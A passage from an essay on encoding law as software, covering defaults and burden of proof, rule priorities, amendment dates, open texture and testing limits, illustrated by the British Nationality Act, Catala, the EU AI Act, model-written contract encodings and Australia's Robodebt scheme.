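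Reading more documents helps only if they are accurate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, describes the exception as allowing categorisation "when strictly necessary" to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Article 5(1)(g) has no such condition, although similar words appear in the definition in Article 3(40). An encoder working from the summary would add a condition that the legislature did not. Official texts also contain errors. In one paragraph of the February 2025 guidelines, the Commission attributes the exception for labelling to Article 5(1)(f), the ban on emotion recognition. An encoder who followed that reference mechanically would attach the exception to the wrong ban.

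Leaving out case law can do more damage. Australia's robodebt system calculated welfare debts from averaged income, and Huggins and colleagues trace part of its failure to how its designers read two sections of the Social Security Act 1991, which set conditions the government must establish before it raises a debt. Courts had held that establishing them requires material of high probative value, meaning strong evidence. Someone who encodes the two sections without the court decisions could easily miss that standard and treat an estimate as proof. In late 2019 a Federal Court judge noted that a debt presumed from averaged tax data was not based on "probative material".

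By then the government had raised debts on this basis for years. Huggins and colleagues report hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts and a resulting class action settlement of more than A$1.8 billion. Adding the case law to the program might not have prevented this, since they also report that averaged income was already known to be a poor proxy.

Encoders cannot read everything that might bear on a provision, so they have to decide where to stop. Huggins and colleagues recommend documenting such choices so that outsiders can review them. For Article 5(1)(g), a note could record that the condition that data for police work be lawfully acquired comes from recital 30 and the guidelines. If the Court of Justice later adopted the broad reading, a maintainer would know which condition to remove.

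### Which date and which period

An amendment to a statute rarely applies to every case still waiting for a decision. Suppose a city pays a heating grant to households with an income below 20,000 euros. The council lowers the limit to 18,000 euros for applications made on or after 1 July. Ana, whose household income is 19,000 euros, applies on 10 May, and the office runs her case through its program on 20 August.

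The encoder wrote the original rule without a date, as `income < 20000`, and changed the number when the amendment came in. The program now applies `income < 18000` and refuses Ana a grant that the law gives her. Restoring the old number would not solve the problem, because the program would then pay households with the same income that applied in August. The encoding needs both versions of the rule:

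`(applied before 1 July AND income < 20000) OR (applied on or after 1 July AND income < 18000)`

A tester who checks the update with new applications won't find the error in the version without dates. The error affects only people who applied before the change and are still waiting, and their number shrinks as the office clears its backlog.

The council at least specified which applications the new limit covers. If it had only said the limit "is 18,000 euros from 1 July", the encoder would have had to choose whether to apply it by the application date, the decision date or the date the household needs the heating. Ana would get the grant if the application date counted, but not if the decision date did.

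Such problems arise in real legislation, including the AI Act. The amending regulation added the two new bans to Article 5 in July 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law, reported that they took effect on 2 December. A program that listed every ban in the amended article without a starting date would have flagged a company in October for breaking a ban that did not yet apply.

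Dates written into the code must be updated when the law changes. For example, the European Union postponed the main duties for the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex III includes systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics but are not banned by Article 5. The choice between the broad and narrow readings therefore also affects which date applies to SecureBio. If the ban covers its system, the system has been illegal since 2 February 2025, when the first bans began to apply. If the exception covers it, the company has until December 2027 to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

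An encoder also has to attach the date to the right event. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date. Suppose a company sells the first copy of a system just before that date and an identical copy a year later. An encoder who checks the date of each sale will impose the new duties on the second copy. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the grace period depends on when the first unit of that type and model came onto the market, so the second copy is covered too, as long as the company hasn't significantly changed the design.

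Rules that count or add things up need a unit of time as well. A market might allow each stallholder to trade on "up to ten days a month", and a seller might trade on the last ten days of May and the first ten of June. If "month" means a calendar month, the seller has kept to the limit in both. If it means any thirty-day period, the seller has traded on twenty days in one period and broken the rule. A tester who tries ten days in the middle of May, then eleven, will get the same answers from both encodings. The choice of unit can matter far more in a benefit such as Britain's Universal Credit, which assesses earnings month by month.

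## Choices about defaults, exceptions and missing facts

A default determines what a program concludes when a fact is missing or its rules conflict. Some statutes set the default by assigning the burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody can prove a fact. Otherwise, the encoder has to pick a default, and an encoder who doesn't think about it will usually get the one built into the programming language.

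### False, not proved and unknown

Suppose a library charges borrowers for books they fail to return. A borrower says she returned a novel through the letterbox, but the catalogue still lists it as on loan. If she later finds it under her bed, the statement "she returned the book" is false. If the librarians search the shelves, ask the staff and find no trace of it, the statement is not proved, and she may still have returned it. If nobody has searched yet, the answer is unknown, and the sensible next step is to search.

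An atom with two values cannot record these differences. Many programs deal with the gap through negation as failure, which means that the program tries to prove a statement from its rules and stored facts and treats it as false if every attempt fails. Under this method, it matters how the encoder words the rule:

- `charge if NOT returned`
- `charge if kept`

The two versions lead to different verdicts when there is no evidence of whether a borrower returned a book. They look equivalent because the borrower must have either returned it or kept it.

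| Situation | `charge if NOT returned` | `charge if kept` |
|---|---|---|
| She finds the book under her bed | charge | charge |
| A search finds no evidence either way | charge | no charge |
| Nobody has searched yet | charge | no charge |

The borrower has to prove that she brought the book back if the encoder names the fact `returned`, but the library has to prove that she didn't if the name is `kept`. An encoder might choose one name because it is shorter and accidentally shift the burden of proof.

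Negation as failure is safe when the program's records are complete. A railway timetable lists every train, so if it shows no train at 3 a.m., there isn't one. COHUBICOL describes the British Nationality Act program's assumption as "unknown = false". Sergot and colleagues found negation as failure adequate in most places where the Act required a "not", especially for exceptions. If nobody can show that an exception covers a person, it is natural to assume it doesn't. Programs that could reason with ordinary negation were also much less efficient, which gave them a practical reason for this default that had nothing to do with citizenship law.

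The main danger is that negation as failure adds an "only if" to every rule, whether or not the legislature intended one, as Robert Kowalski, a member of the group, later explained in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. An encoder writes that people are citizens if they meet certain conditions, and the program then behaves as though nobody else can be a citizen. Parliament sometimes does intend this. Under section 37(4) of the Act, for example, nobody can have the status of a Commonwealth citizen "otherwise than under this Act". Kowalski proposes that encoders declare when they have written all the rules for a concept, and that the program treat what it cannot prove as false only for those concepts. The declaration could be wrong, but a reviewer could at least find it.

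Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, treats legal conditions as false until a rule establishes them, but gives no default to other data, such as dates and sums of money (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, *Catala*, 2021). If the program needs one of these values and it is missing, the program stops with an error. The paper's main example is a US tax rule that exempts up to $250,000 of the gain on a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A clerk who leaves out the periods of residence gets an error, but one who enters an empty list because the seller has lost the paperwork will probably get zero days of residence and a taxable gain.

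### An abandoned infant

Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. The law treats such a baby, "unless the contrary is shown", as born there after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country. The baby is therefore a citizen by default, and anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise.

Sergot and colleagues first wrote the condition about parents as a double negative. The baby is a citizen if it is *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If the program reads both words as negation as failure, it reasons about a baby with unknown parents like this:

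1. It looks for a parent who qualifies and finds none.
2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. It takes this conclusion as proof of the contrary and refuses citizenship.

This is the opposite of what the Act is meant to do. The inner "not" must mean that somebody has shown that the parents don't qualify, but in the group's version of Prolog, "not" meant only that the program couldn't prove that they do. The group replaced "not born in the U.K." with "born outside the U.K.", a positive statement, so that a failure to prove it would not count against the baby. For the parents, they required the program to identify both a father and a mother and establish that neither qualified. They left the user to say whether an identified parent had been a citizen or settled, since writing out every way of not being a citizen would have taken too long.

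Under this version, a baby is a citizen as long as either parent remains unknown. That seems a fair reading of the default, but it works only if every child has a father. Under the Act, a man is the father only of his legitimate children. Suppose the police find the baby's mother, who is unmarried and was visiting the country as a tourist. If the program applies the Act's definition of "father", it will never find one and will keep treating the baby as a citizen, even though the baby's only parent under the Act does not qualify.

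Proof can also turn up years later. Say the police find a baby girl in 1984, the program concludes that she is a citizen, and in 2004 a DNA test identifies both parents as tourists. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that the program would have to withdraw its conclusion, and they found no provision in the Act for this case. If someone reruns the program with the new facts, it will conclude that she never acquired citizenship under section 1(2). Any citizenship her children derived from hers would also be in doubt.

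An encoder could defend this result, since the Act sets no deadline for showing the contrary. But under the group's program, a living person can lose citizenship only by renouncing it or being deprived of it, and discovering a parent is neither. An encoder who gave more weight to this would let her remain a citizen after 2004, and would have to make the program store both the proof and its date. A compromise would end her citizenship in 2004 without affecting the previous twenty years, but the Act does not mention that either. The Act leaves the question open, and simply rerunning the program would take away her citizenship because of how Prolog works. The program should therefore keep the earlier verdict in force, report that new evidence contradicts it, and pass the case to someone with authority to decide.

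### When two rules collide

Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. Defeasible logic, which the three encoders in the Australian copyright experiment used, is designed for this pattern. It lets one rule defeat another, and the encoder states which rule is stronger. Suppose a town has two parking rules:

- *r*: a person with a resident's permit may park in Mill Street.
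- *s*: nobody may park in Mill Street on market day.

Anna has a permit and parks there on market day. Both rules apply to her, and the verdict depends entirely on their priority.

| Priority | Verdict for Anna |
|---|---|
| *s* is stronger than *r* | she may not park |
| *r* is stronger than *s* | she may park |
| none stated | no conclusion |

On every other day, all three versions let Anna park, so a tester who forgets to check market day won't notice any difference. The conflict can't be settled by choosing the more specific rule, as lawyers often do, because *r* is more specific about people and *s* is more specific about days.

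Legislatures sometimes state which rule takes priority. In Kowalski's example, section 40 of the Nationality Act, two subsections allow the Secretary of State to deprive someone of citizenship "subject to the provisions of this section", and another forbids it unless the Secretary of State is satisfied that keeping the person as a citizen would not be conducive to the public good. The words "subject to" show that the prohibition overrides the permissions. An encoder who gave the subsections equal priority could produce a program that both allows and forbids the same decision.

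Catala combines a base rule with exceptions. When it needs a value, such as a tax rate, it proceeds as follows:

1. It collects every rule that sets the value and checks which of them apply.
2. If none applies, it stops with an error. If exactly one applies, it uses that rule.
3. If several apply, it uses the one that the encoder has marked as an exception to all the others. If there is no such rule, it stops with an error.

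The Catala handbook uses a fictional income tax to show how exceptions can conflict. The normal rate is 20%, but people with two or more children pay 15%, and people who earn less than $10,000 pay nothing. A mother of two who earns $9,000 qualifies for both exceptions. The program stops because it has no rule for which exception takes priority. The handbook then gives priority to the low-income exemption, because its article comes later and the result is better for the taxpayer, and calls this a "legal decision". The mother therefore owes nothing, but under the opposite priority she would owe 15%, or $1,350.

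An ordinary programming language might have hidden the problem. Encoders often write exceptions as a chain of "if" and "else if", and the program applies the first one that fits. The mother's tax would then depend on which exception the encoder typed first. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) explain in *CUTECat* that Catala reports a conflict even when both exceptions lead to the same result. This is useful because an amendment to one of the two rates would make the results differ. Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that searches for inputs that trigger such errors. It can find a missing priority between two rules but not a wrong one, because a program with the wrong priority runs without reporting an error.

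Catala can't detect a badly written exception either. The handbook's fictional statute exempts people who earn *less than* $10,000, but its code exempts anyone who earns $10,000 *or less*. A childless person who earns exactly $10,000 owes $2,000 under the text and nothing under the program. The handbook warns of another mistake. One article taxes incomes over $100,000 at 30%, and a later one lowers this to 25% in overseas territories. The second article is an exception to the first, but it doesn't inherit the income condition. If the encoder forgets to repeat that condition, a childless person overseas who earns $40,000 will pay 25% instead of 20%, an extra $2,000.

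### A gym contract and the burden of proof

Under Article 3 of the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that a consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Article 3(2) adds that a term always counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence it. If a business claims that a standard term was individually negotiated, the business has to prove it.

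Vernie and Grabmair's study of nine language models, the source of the police scenario, also describes a dispute over a gym membership. Maria signs a contract that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500, regardless of fault. The manager made the clause up during the sign-up meeting instead of taking it from a template. Maria had no chance to change it, and the manager can't prove that they negotiated it. The clause is unfair under the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, but not under the one by Kimi K2.5.

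GLM and Kimi disagree about one operator. Let `drafted` mean that the gym wrote the clause in advance, and `unproved` that it has failed to prove negotiation. A clause counts as "not individually negotiated", and is therefore open to review, under these formulas:

- GLM-5.1: `drafted OR unproved`
- Kimi K2.5: `drafted AND unproved`

| Clause | `drafted` | `unproved` | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
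| Template clause, no proof of negotiation | yes | yes | review | review |
| Template clause, gym proves negotiation | yes | no | review | no review |
| Improvised clause, no proof (Maria) | no | yes | review | no review |
| Improvised clause, gym proves negotiation | no | no | no review | no review |

Vernie and Grabmair consider Kimi's encoding wrong because it treats the burden of proof, a procedural safeguard for consumers, as an extra condition that the consumer must meet. Under this encoding, Maria's clause escapes review because the manager improvised it.

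The mistake is easy to miss because Kimi's formula works well for template clauses, the usual kind in consumer contracts. It even does better than GLM's when the gym proves that it negotiated a template clause. But if `drafted` also required that the consumer couldn't influence the clause, as Article 3(2) does, GLM's formula would be correct in that row too.

GLM gets Maria's case right for a doubtful reason. The directive places the burden of proof on a business that claims to have negotiated a *standard* term, and an improvised clause is hardly standard. A better reason is that Maria could not influence the clause, so she did not negotiate it in the ordinary sense of Article 3(1). Vernie and Grabmair point out that neither encoding allows for this. Both treat the test for terms drafted in advance as the definition of "not individually negotiated", although under Article 3(2) meeting that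 test is sufficient but not necessary.

Maria can lose her protection under both encodings because of this shared error. If an official reasons that the burden-of-proof rule doesn't cover improvised clauses and enters "no" for `unproved`, both formulas give "no review", although nothing about the meeting has changed. Comparing the two encodings would not reveal the error, because both give the same result.

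An encoder could avoid this by expressing the burden of proof as the default value of another atom, not as a separate atom. For a standard clause, the rule could be `review if NOT negotiated`, with `negotiated` false until the gym proves it. Negation as failure then puts the burden on the gym, as the directive requires. If the encoder instead named the atom `imposed` and wrote `review if imposed`, the consumer would have to prove that the gym imposed the clause. For an improvised clause, the encoder would have to check national law or court decisions to find out who bears the burden, because this sentence of the directive does not settle it.

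### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's robodebt system calculated welfare debts by averaging the annual income in people's tax records. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes how many debts came from comparing this average with the income people had reported while receiving payments. The system used the average in place of missing evidence about income in individual fortnights.

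The person in the earlier example earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the second half. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, rates invented to keep the sums simple. The person claims only while out of work and correctly reports earning nothing.

| Each fortnight out of work | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
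|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$400 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of A$5,200 for a person who owes nothing. The annual figure alone isn't enough to determine what the person owes. If the person earned all A$26,000 before the first claim, the debt is zero. If the person earned at least A$1,400 in every fortnight on benefit and didn't report it, the whole A$7,800 was an overpayment. The tax record is consistent with both cases and with debts between them, but the program returns a single precise amount.

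Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so tests with steady earners would have passed, but it fails for people with irregular work. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote an expert report on the scheme, adds that students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

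In submissions for one of the people the government pursued, Victoria Legal Aid argued that the alleged debt rested on a "predictive and speculative judgment" about income over a financial year, a period that the Social Security Act did not make relevant. According to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*, the government admitted during a later class action that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data, and promised to refund about A$751 million. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* reports that in 2021 the Federal Court declared such debt decisions invalid, with some qualifications, where they relied solely on averaging. The judge estimated that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from roughly 433,000 people, according to Jenkins (2021) in *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious'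 to senior public servants, judge finds*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, began its inquiry in August 2022. It concluded that income averaging, as the government used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its finding that robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

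Evidence that the commission uncovered also reopened the class action. Beach (2026) approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment of 23 June, after the court set aside the original one. The new settlement totals A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier agreement for A$112 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

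AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the robodebt compensation payments were due before the end of 2026 and that the government planned to exempt them from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, a welfare office might count the compensation as income and cut the recipient's benefits. Parliament passed the necessary bill in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

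### Assuming an answer or asking a person

Someone could object that any system has to make assumptions when facts are missing. A welfare office rarely has every payslip, and it can't postpone each decision until it does. Human officials also decide cases on incomplete evidence, and courts have rules on the burden of proof because some facts can't be established.

This is a good argument for having defaults, but it doesn't support leaving them to the encoder. In Robodebt, the law already set a default that the government could not demand money until it had established a debt. Averaging reversed this, so people had to disprove a figure the program had made up. The foundling clause and the directive also set defaults, at least in their central cases, and an encoder can follow them.

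Where the law supplies no default, the program can return "unknown" and refer the case to a person. It only needs to do this when the missing fact could change the verdict. An `OR` is true if any part is true, and an `AND` is false if any part is false, even if other parts are unknown. For example, once the retention period has expired, the hospital that lost its correspondence with a patient must delete the file if either ground is enough for deletion. If the law requires both grounds, the answer depends on the missing letter, and somebody has to look for it.

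But referral takes a lot of staff time. An hour of checking for each of the 433,000 people in the robodebt scheme would have kept about 250 officials busy for a year. The delays would also fall on people with irregular lives, such as casual workers and students, while people with steady jobs would get an answer at once. The Catala handbook makes a similar argument against automating only the simple cases, saying that this would widen the digital divide and confuse both users and caseworkers. It proposes that lawyers and programmers settle the difficult cases together in advance. That works for the mother of two with a low income, because the conflict in her case is visible in the rules, but it can't supply missing facts, such as what a particular casual worker earned in March.

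When the verdict is "unknown", the office also needs a rule for whether to pay the claimant during the inquiry. Paying risks an overpayment that the office must later recover, but a tenant who isn't paid can lose their home, and a payment six months later won't restore it. So there is a good case for continuing to pay, as long as the claimant knows that the decision is provisional. Alleged debts are easier to handle, since an office that lacks the resources to check one can leave it uncollected.

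## Why nobody can check every case in advance

A misplaced bracket or a bad default does no harm if somebody finds it before the program goes into use. An office might therefore hope to prevent unjust verdicts by checking its encoding against every possible case. The argument that it can't do so has four premises:

1. An encoding returns a verdict for every combination of its atoms, and the number of combinations doubles with each atom.
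2. People write tests for cases they have already thought of.
3. The world produces cases that the chosen atoms cannot describe.
4. The authoritative reading of a provision often comes later, when a court decides a real dispute.

If all four are true of a rule, its encoding will go into use with many verdicts that nobody has checked, and some will probably be wrong.

### How the combinations grow

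The data-retention rule, with three atoms, has eight combinations. A rule with *n* atoms has 2ⁿ, so twenty atoms give 1,048,576. A set of 500 tests covers less than 0.05 per cent of them. A lawyer who spent one minute on each combination would need about ten years of full-time work to check them all, and about ten thousand years if the rule had thirty atoms.

The task is easier than these figures suggest. Some combinations are impossible, since nobody is both under 18 and over 65, and the results for some others can be inferred from tests already done. Suppose an applicant for a housing grant must meet twenty conditions. A tester could try one applicant who meets all twenty, and twenty more who each lack a different one. If meeting an extra condition can never count against an applicant, these 21 tests also settle the other million or so combinations, because someone who lacks two conditions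 can't do better than someone who lacks only one of them.

The shortcut fails if the law has an exception that breaks this pattern. Say two of the conditions are a tenancy and a registered address, and another section of the statute also gives the grant to homeless people, who have neither. An applicant who has only one of the two still gets nothing, so an encoding without the exception passes all 21 tests but refuses every homeless applicant. Testing every pair of missing conditions would take another 190 cases, one of which is the homeless applicant. But a tester who doesn't know about the exception will mark that refusal as correct. Finding the mistake depends on knowing about the exception, and a tester who does can check that case without running the other 189.

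Computers can do some of this work. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can check a million combinations in moments, and often far more, because it rules out whole groups at once. It can prove that nobody can receive two incompatible benefits, or produce a counterexample. It can also compare two encodings and list the edge cases on which they disagree. But it can't determine which encoding is right unless somebody supplies the right answers, and a complete set of right answers would itself be a correct encoding. It also can't account for a fact that the encoding doesn't represent.

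### Where tests come from

A tester can invent cases, take them from old files or look for them in court decisions. Invented cases tend to follow the reading the tester already has in mind. Someone who thinks of a "household" as a family will test families of various sizes and may never try four students in a shared flat. Old files contain mostly ordinary applications, on which rival encodings usually agree.

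Court decisions are more useful because they record real disagreements, but they are an unrepresentative sample. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) cites the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who thought litigated cases were about as typical of disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is of normal life. People go to court when they have a reason and the money to sue, so a wrong reading that costs each person thirty euros may never reach a judge. The team behind the Australian copyright experiment tried its encodings only on selected court decisions and left more rigorous testing to later research.

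A computer can also generate random cases that a tester wouldn't think of, but someone still has to work out the right answer for each one, and every case only combines the same atoms. *Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022), a book on the legitimacy of rules in software, describes a designer who expects conditions A, B and C. The finished program can't respond to D or G, however important they turn out to be, until someone changes the code.

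### Open texture

If the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann was right, an encoder cannot list D, G and everything else at the start. He argued in 1945 that nobody can complete such a list, because most words for things in the world have an open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. He conceded that such things do not happen, but thought it enough for his argument that they could.

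Shapiro and Roberts take a more realistic example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" was clear as long as the same woman produced the egg and carried the baby. Medicine now allows these to be different women, and a third may bring up the child. Someone who encoded a nationality law before this was possible had no reason to break the atom "the mother is a citizen" into separate conditions. If a citizen supplies the egg and a foreign woman carries the baby, an official has to enter true or false, and the program will treat the answer as a plain fact.

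Open texture differs from vagueness because people know in advance where a vague word will cause trouble. "Tall" is vague, but a rule can set the limit at 1.835 metres, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use. Waismann wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." With open texture, nobody can write the more accurate rule in advance because nobody knows where the doubt will arise. Open texture also differs from uncertainty about facts. Measuring a man will settle whether he is 1.82 or 1.85 metres tall, but the hospital can know everything about the egg and the birth and still not know which woman the statute refers to.

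Ben-Yami objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries, and that he wrongly regards open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The first objection matters less for code than for ordinary speech. English speakers can share a practice of using "cat" without defining it, but a program has only the boundaries that somebody wrote into it or that a user supplies with each answer.

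### No vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example is a rule in Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He calls the clear cases the core of the meaning of "vehicle" and the debatable ones its penumbra.

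An encoder in 1958 might have chosen three atoms: `wheels`, `motor` and `seat`, which is true if the thing has room for a person. The program bans whatever has all three:

`ban if wheels AND motor AND seat`

| Object | `wheels` | `motor` | `seat` | Verdict | Relevant fact without an atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | yes | yes | yes | banned | none |
| Bicycle | yes | no | yes | allowed | its speed |
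| Battery-powered toy car with a child in it | yes | yes | yes | banned | it moves at walking pace |
| Helicopter with skids | no | yes | yes | allowed | it lands on the lawn |
| Delivery robot weighing 200 kilos | yes | yes | no | allowed | its weight |
| Army truck on a pedestal | yes | yes | yes | banned | it stays where it is |

Teaching notes from Pomona College describe similar results, with a mechanical definition of "vehicle" that allows helicopters to land but bans large toy cars. A careful encoder could have foreseen both, since Hart's list includes toy cars and aeroplanes. The delivery robot is harder to foresee. In 1958 almost every motorized, wheeled machine heavy enough to injure someone had a driver's seat, so requiring a `seat` looked like a sensible way to let children bring model cars. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can become apparent when such a background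 assumption fails.

The truck example comes from *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), a reply to Hart. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens find it ugly and invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller argues that nobody can apply the rule without some idea of its purpose. People don't notice this with a noisy car, which has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or pedestrians' safety, but a truck on a pedestal threatens neither.

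In the table, the memorial truck and the family car have the same values. There are 256 ways to assign "banned" or "allowed" to the eight combinations of three atoms, and all of them treat the two vehicles alike. Changing the operators therefore can't produce a formula with these atoms that bans the car and admits the truck. A solver could check all eight combinations without finding anything wrong.

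The encoder could add a fourth atom, `mobile`, but would then have to define it. If it means "moving now", drivers may park on the lawn. If it means "able to move", the program still bans a memorial in working order. Schauer describes a range from a bronzed tank with its parts welded together to a working truck without its keys, and thinks the point where a thing stops being a vehicle is debatable. The phrase "disabled vehicle" suggests that a vehicle doesn't have to work. The encoder would probably think of adding `mobile` only after somebody had proposed the memorial.

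Hart's bicycles are a much less strange example than Waismann's giant cat. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, considers this a difference of degree, because how foreseeable a case is depends on who is trying to foresee it. Schauer distinguishes more sharply between doubts that people can anticipate while drafting a rule, such as those about Hart's bicycles, and the doubts they can't anticipate, which were Waismann's point. Schauer's distinction seems more useful for encoders, because they can settle the question of bicycles beforehand or mark it for a person to decide, but can do neither with a robot that nobody has invented.

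Schauer also distinguishes doubt about language from doubt about law. The philosopher J. L. Austin gave an example of doubt about language: if a goldfinch suddenly exploded, people would not know whether to call it a goldfinch. Most people would call Fuller's truck a vehicle, so the doubt there is about whether the law should apply the word when the result is silly. Hart later held that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) rejects the claim that law must be open in this way. A legal system may accept some bad results so that judges and police officers can't rewrite its rules, and under such a system the program would be right to ban the truck. But the encoding could still get the delivery robot wrong, because the robot may well be a vehicle in ordinary language even though it has no seat.

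### The ruling comes later

Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the park example from a real case. In October 1919 the United States made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. The Act defined "motor vehicle" to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle received three years in prison for transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma.

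An encoder might well have turned the closing phrase into `self-propelled AND carries people or goods AND NOT built for rails`, which is true of an aeroplane. The appeals court in *McBoyle v. United States* also concluded that the phrase included aeroplanes, and even motorboats. Justice Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reversed the conviction in March 1931. He reasoned that "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land, and that a criminal law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, but nobody had mentioned them in the debates in Congress. The Act had been in force for more than eleven years before the Supreme Court ruled, and until then a cautious encoder could have cited an appeals court for the wrong answer.

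Australian federal courts can't give advance rulings. Under the constitution, they may hear a matter only if there is some immediate right, duty or liability to determine, so an agency can't ask them to approve its encoding of a welfare statute before launch. Somebody has to receive a decision, dispute it and take it to court. The ruling then concerns that person's facts, and a later court may read the provision differently when the facts are slightly different. Meanwhile, the program keeps deciding cases, as robodebt did for more than four years.

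The 1919 Act had the same gap on paper, and a human official would also have had to decide what to do about the first stolen aeroplane. But a statute can leave a question open until someone decides it. A park keeper who sees a crane lowering an army truck onto a pedestal can find this strange, telephone the council and wait, whereas a program applies the answer already written into it. Keepers in two parks may also disagree about the truck, which alerts the council to a question it needs to answer. Two copies of the program will give the same answer, so the council gets no such warning.

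In Diver's example, a speed camera can register whether a car is above the limit, but not that the driver is taking an injured passenger to hospital. If a person checks the photographs before fines go out, they can spare an ambulance the penalty. An encoder can build in such reviews, or let the program return "unknown". But a program that refers only doubtful cases to a person has to detect the doubt from its atoms. The truck's atoms are "yes, yes, yes", the same as any family car's, so the program would not refer it to anyone.

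Congress knew how to be precise about aircraft. The Supreme Court cited a 1922 tariff law that extended the word "vehicle" to the air and a 1930 one that expressly excluded aircraft. But a legislature can amend a law to fix a problem only after somebody notices it. People who wrongly receive a benefit have little reason to report the mistake, and people wrongly denied one may assume the computer is right. An amendment also won't help those who have already lost their case unless it applies retroactively. If the amendment adds a condition, the encoder may need a new atom, which doubles the number of combinations again.

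### A rule that people can check completely

Most of the argument doesn't apply to a narrow arithmetic rule. Suppose the car park beside the park limits each stay to 24 hours, with the first 30 minutes free and each further minute costing 2 cents. If the program counts whole minutes, it has 1,440 possible inputs. A computer can list the price for each, and a clerk with a spreadsheet can work out the right prices independently. If the encoder has started charging at minute 30 instead of minute 31, the two lists will differ.

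Adding more numbers would still multiply the possible inputs, but this would matter much less, because arithmetic gives the right answer for each, such as 90 for 2 times 45, and nobody has to wait for a court ruling. The tester doesn't have to think of unusual stays, since the list includes them all. Open texture isn't a problem for the calculation either. Zeifert explains that Waismann contrasted the open texture of words for things in the world with the closed texture of mathematical concepts.

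The remaining risk is in the words that define what the numbers measure. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct too, but it used the wrong period. In the car park rule, the risky word is "stay". When the council wrote the rule, few drivers would have come back every half hour to move their cars and save a few cents. A self-driving car can leave after 29 minutes, circle the block and return, all day long, and the program will correctly calculate a price of zero for each stay.

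## What makes a verdict unjust when the code runs correctly

People who receive a bad verdict often say the computer got it wrong. This can mean four different things, each with its own remedy. Suppose a town council gives a free bus pass to anyone who has lived in the town for five years and applies at the town hall by 31 March, and a program decides the applications.

### Four kinds of bad verdict

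The encoder may have misread the law. If the code requires people to apply *before* 31 March, the program refuses those who apply on 31 March, although the rule plainly includes them. The encoder and whoever approved the code are at fault, and the council has to correct the program and reconsider the refusals. Robodebt was a misreading of the law on a far larger scale.

The encoder may instead have taken one side of a real dispute. Say a student kept her room at her parents' house but spent two of the five years at a university elsewhere. A lawyer could argue either way about whether she "lived" in the town. The encoder has to choose an answer for the program to work, and is at fault only for hiding the choice. A court ruling or a clearer rule would settle the question.

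Sometimes a program follows the words of a rule where a court would depart from them. A flood closes the town hall for the last week of March, and a man who has lived in the town all his life applies on 2 April. Under the rule's wording he is clearly late, but few judges would hold him to a deadline he couldn't meet. Neither the council nor the encoder has been careless, but the man still needs somebody with the authority to make an exception.

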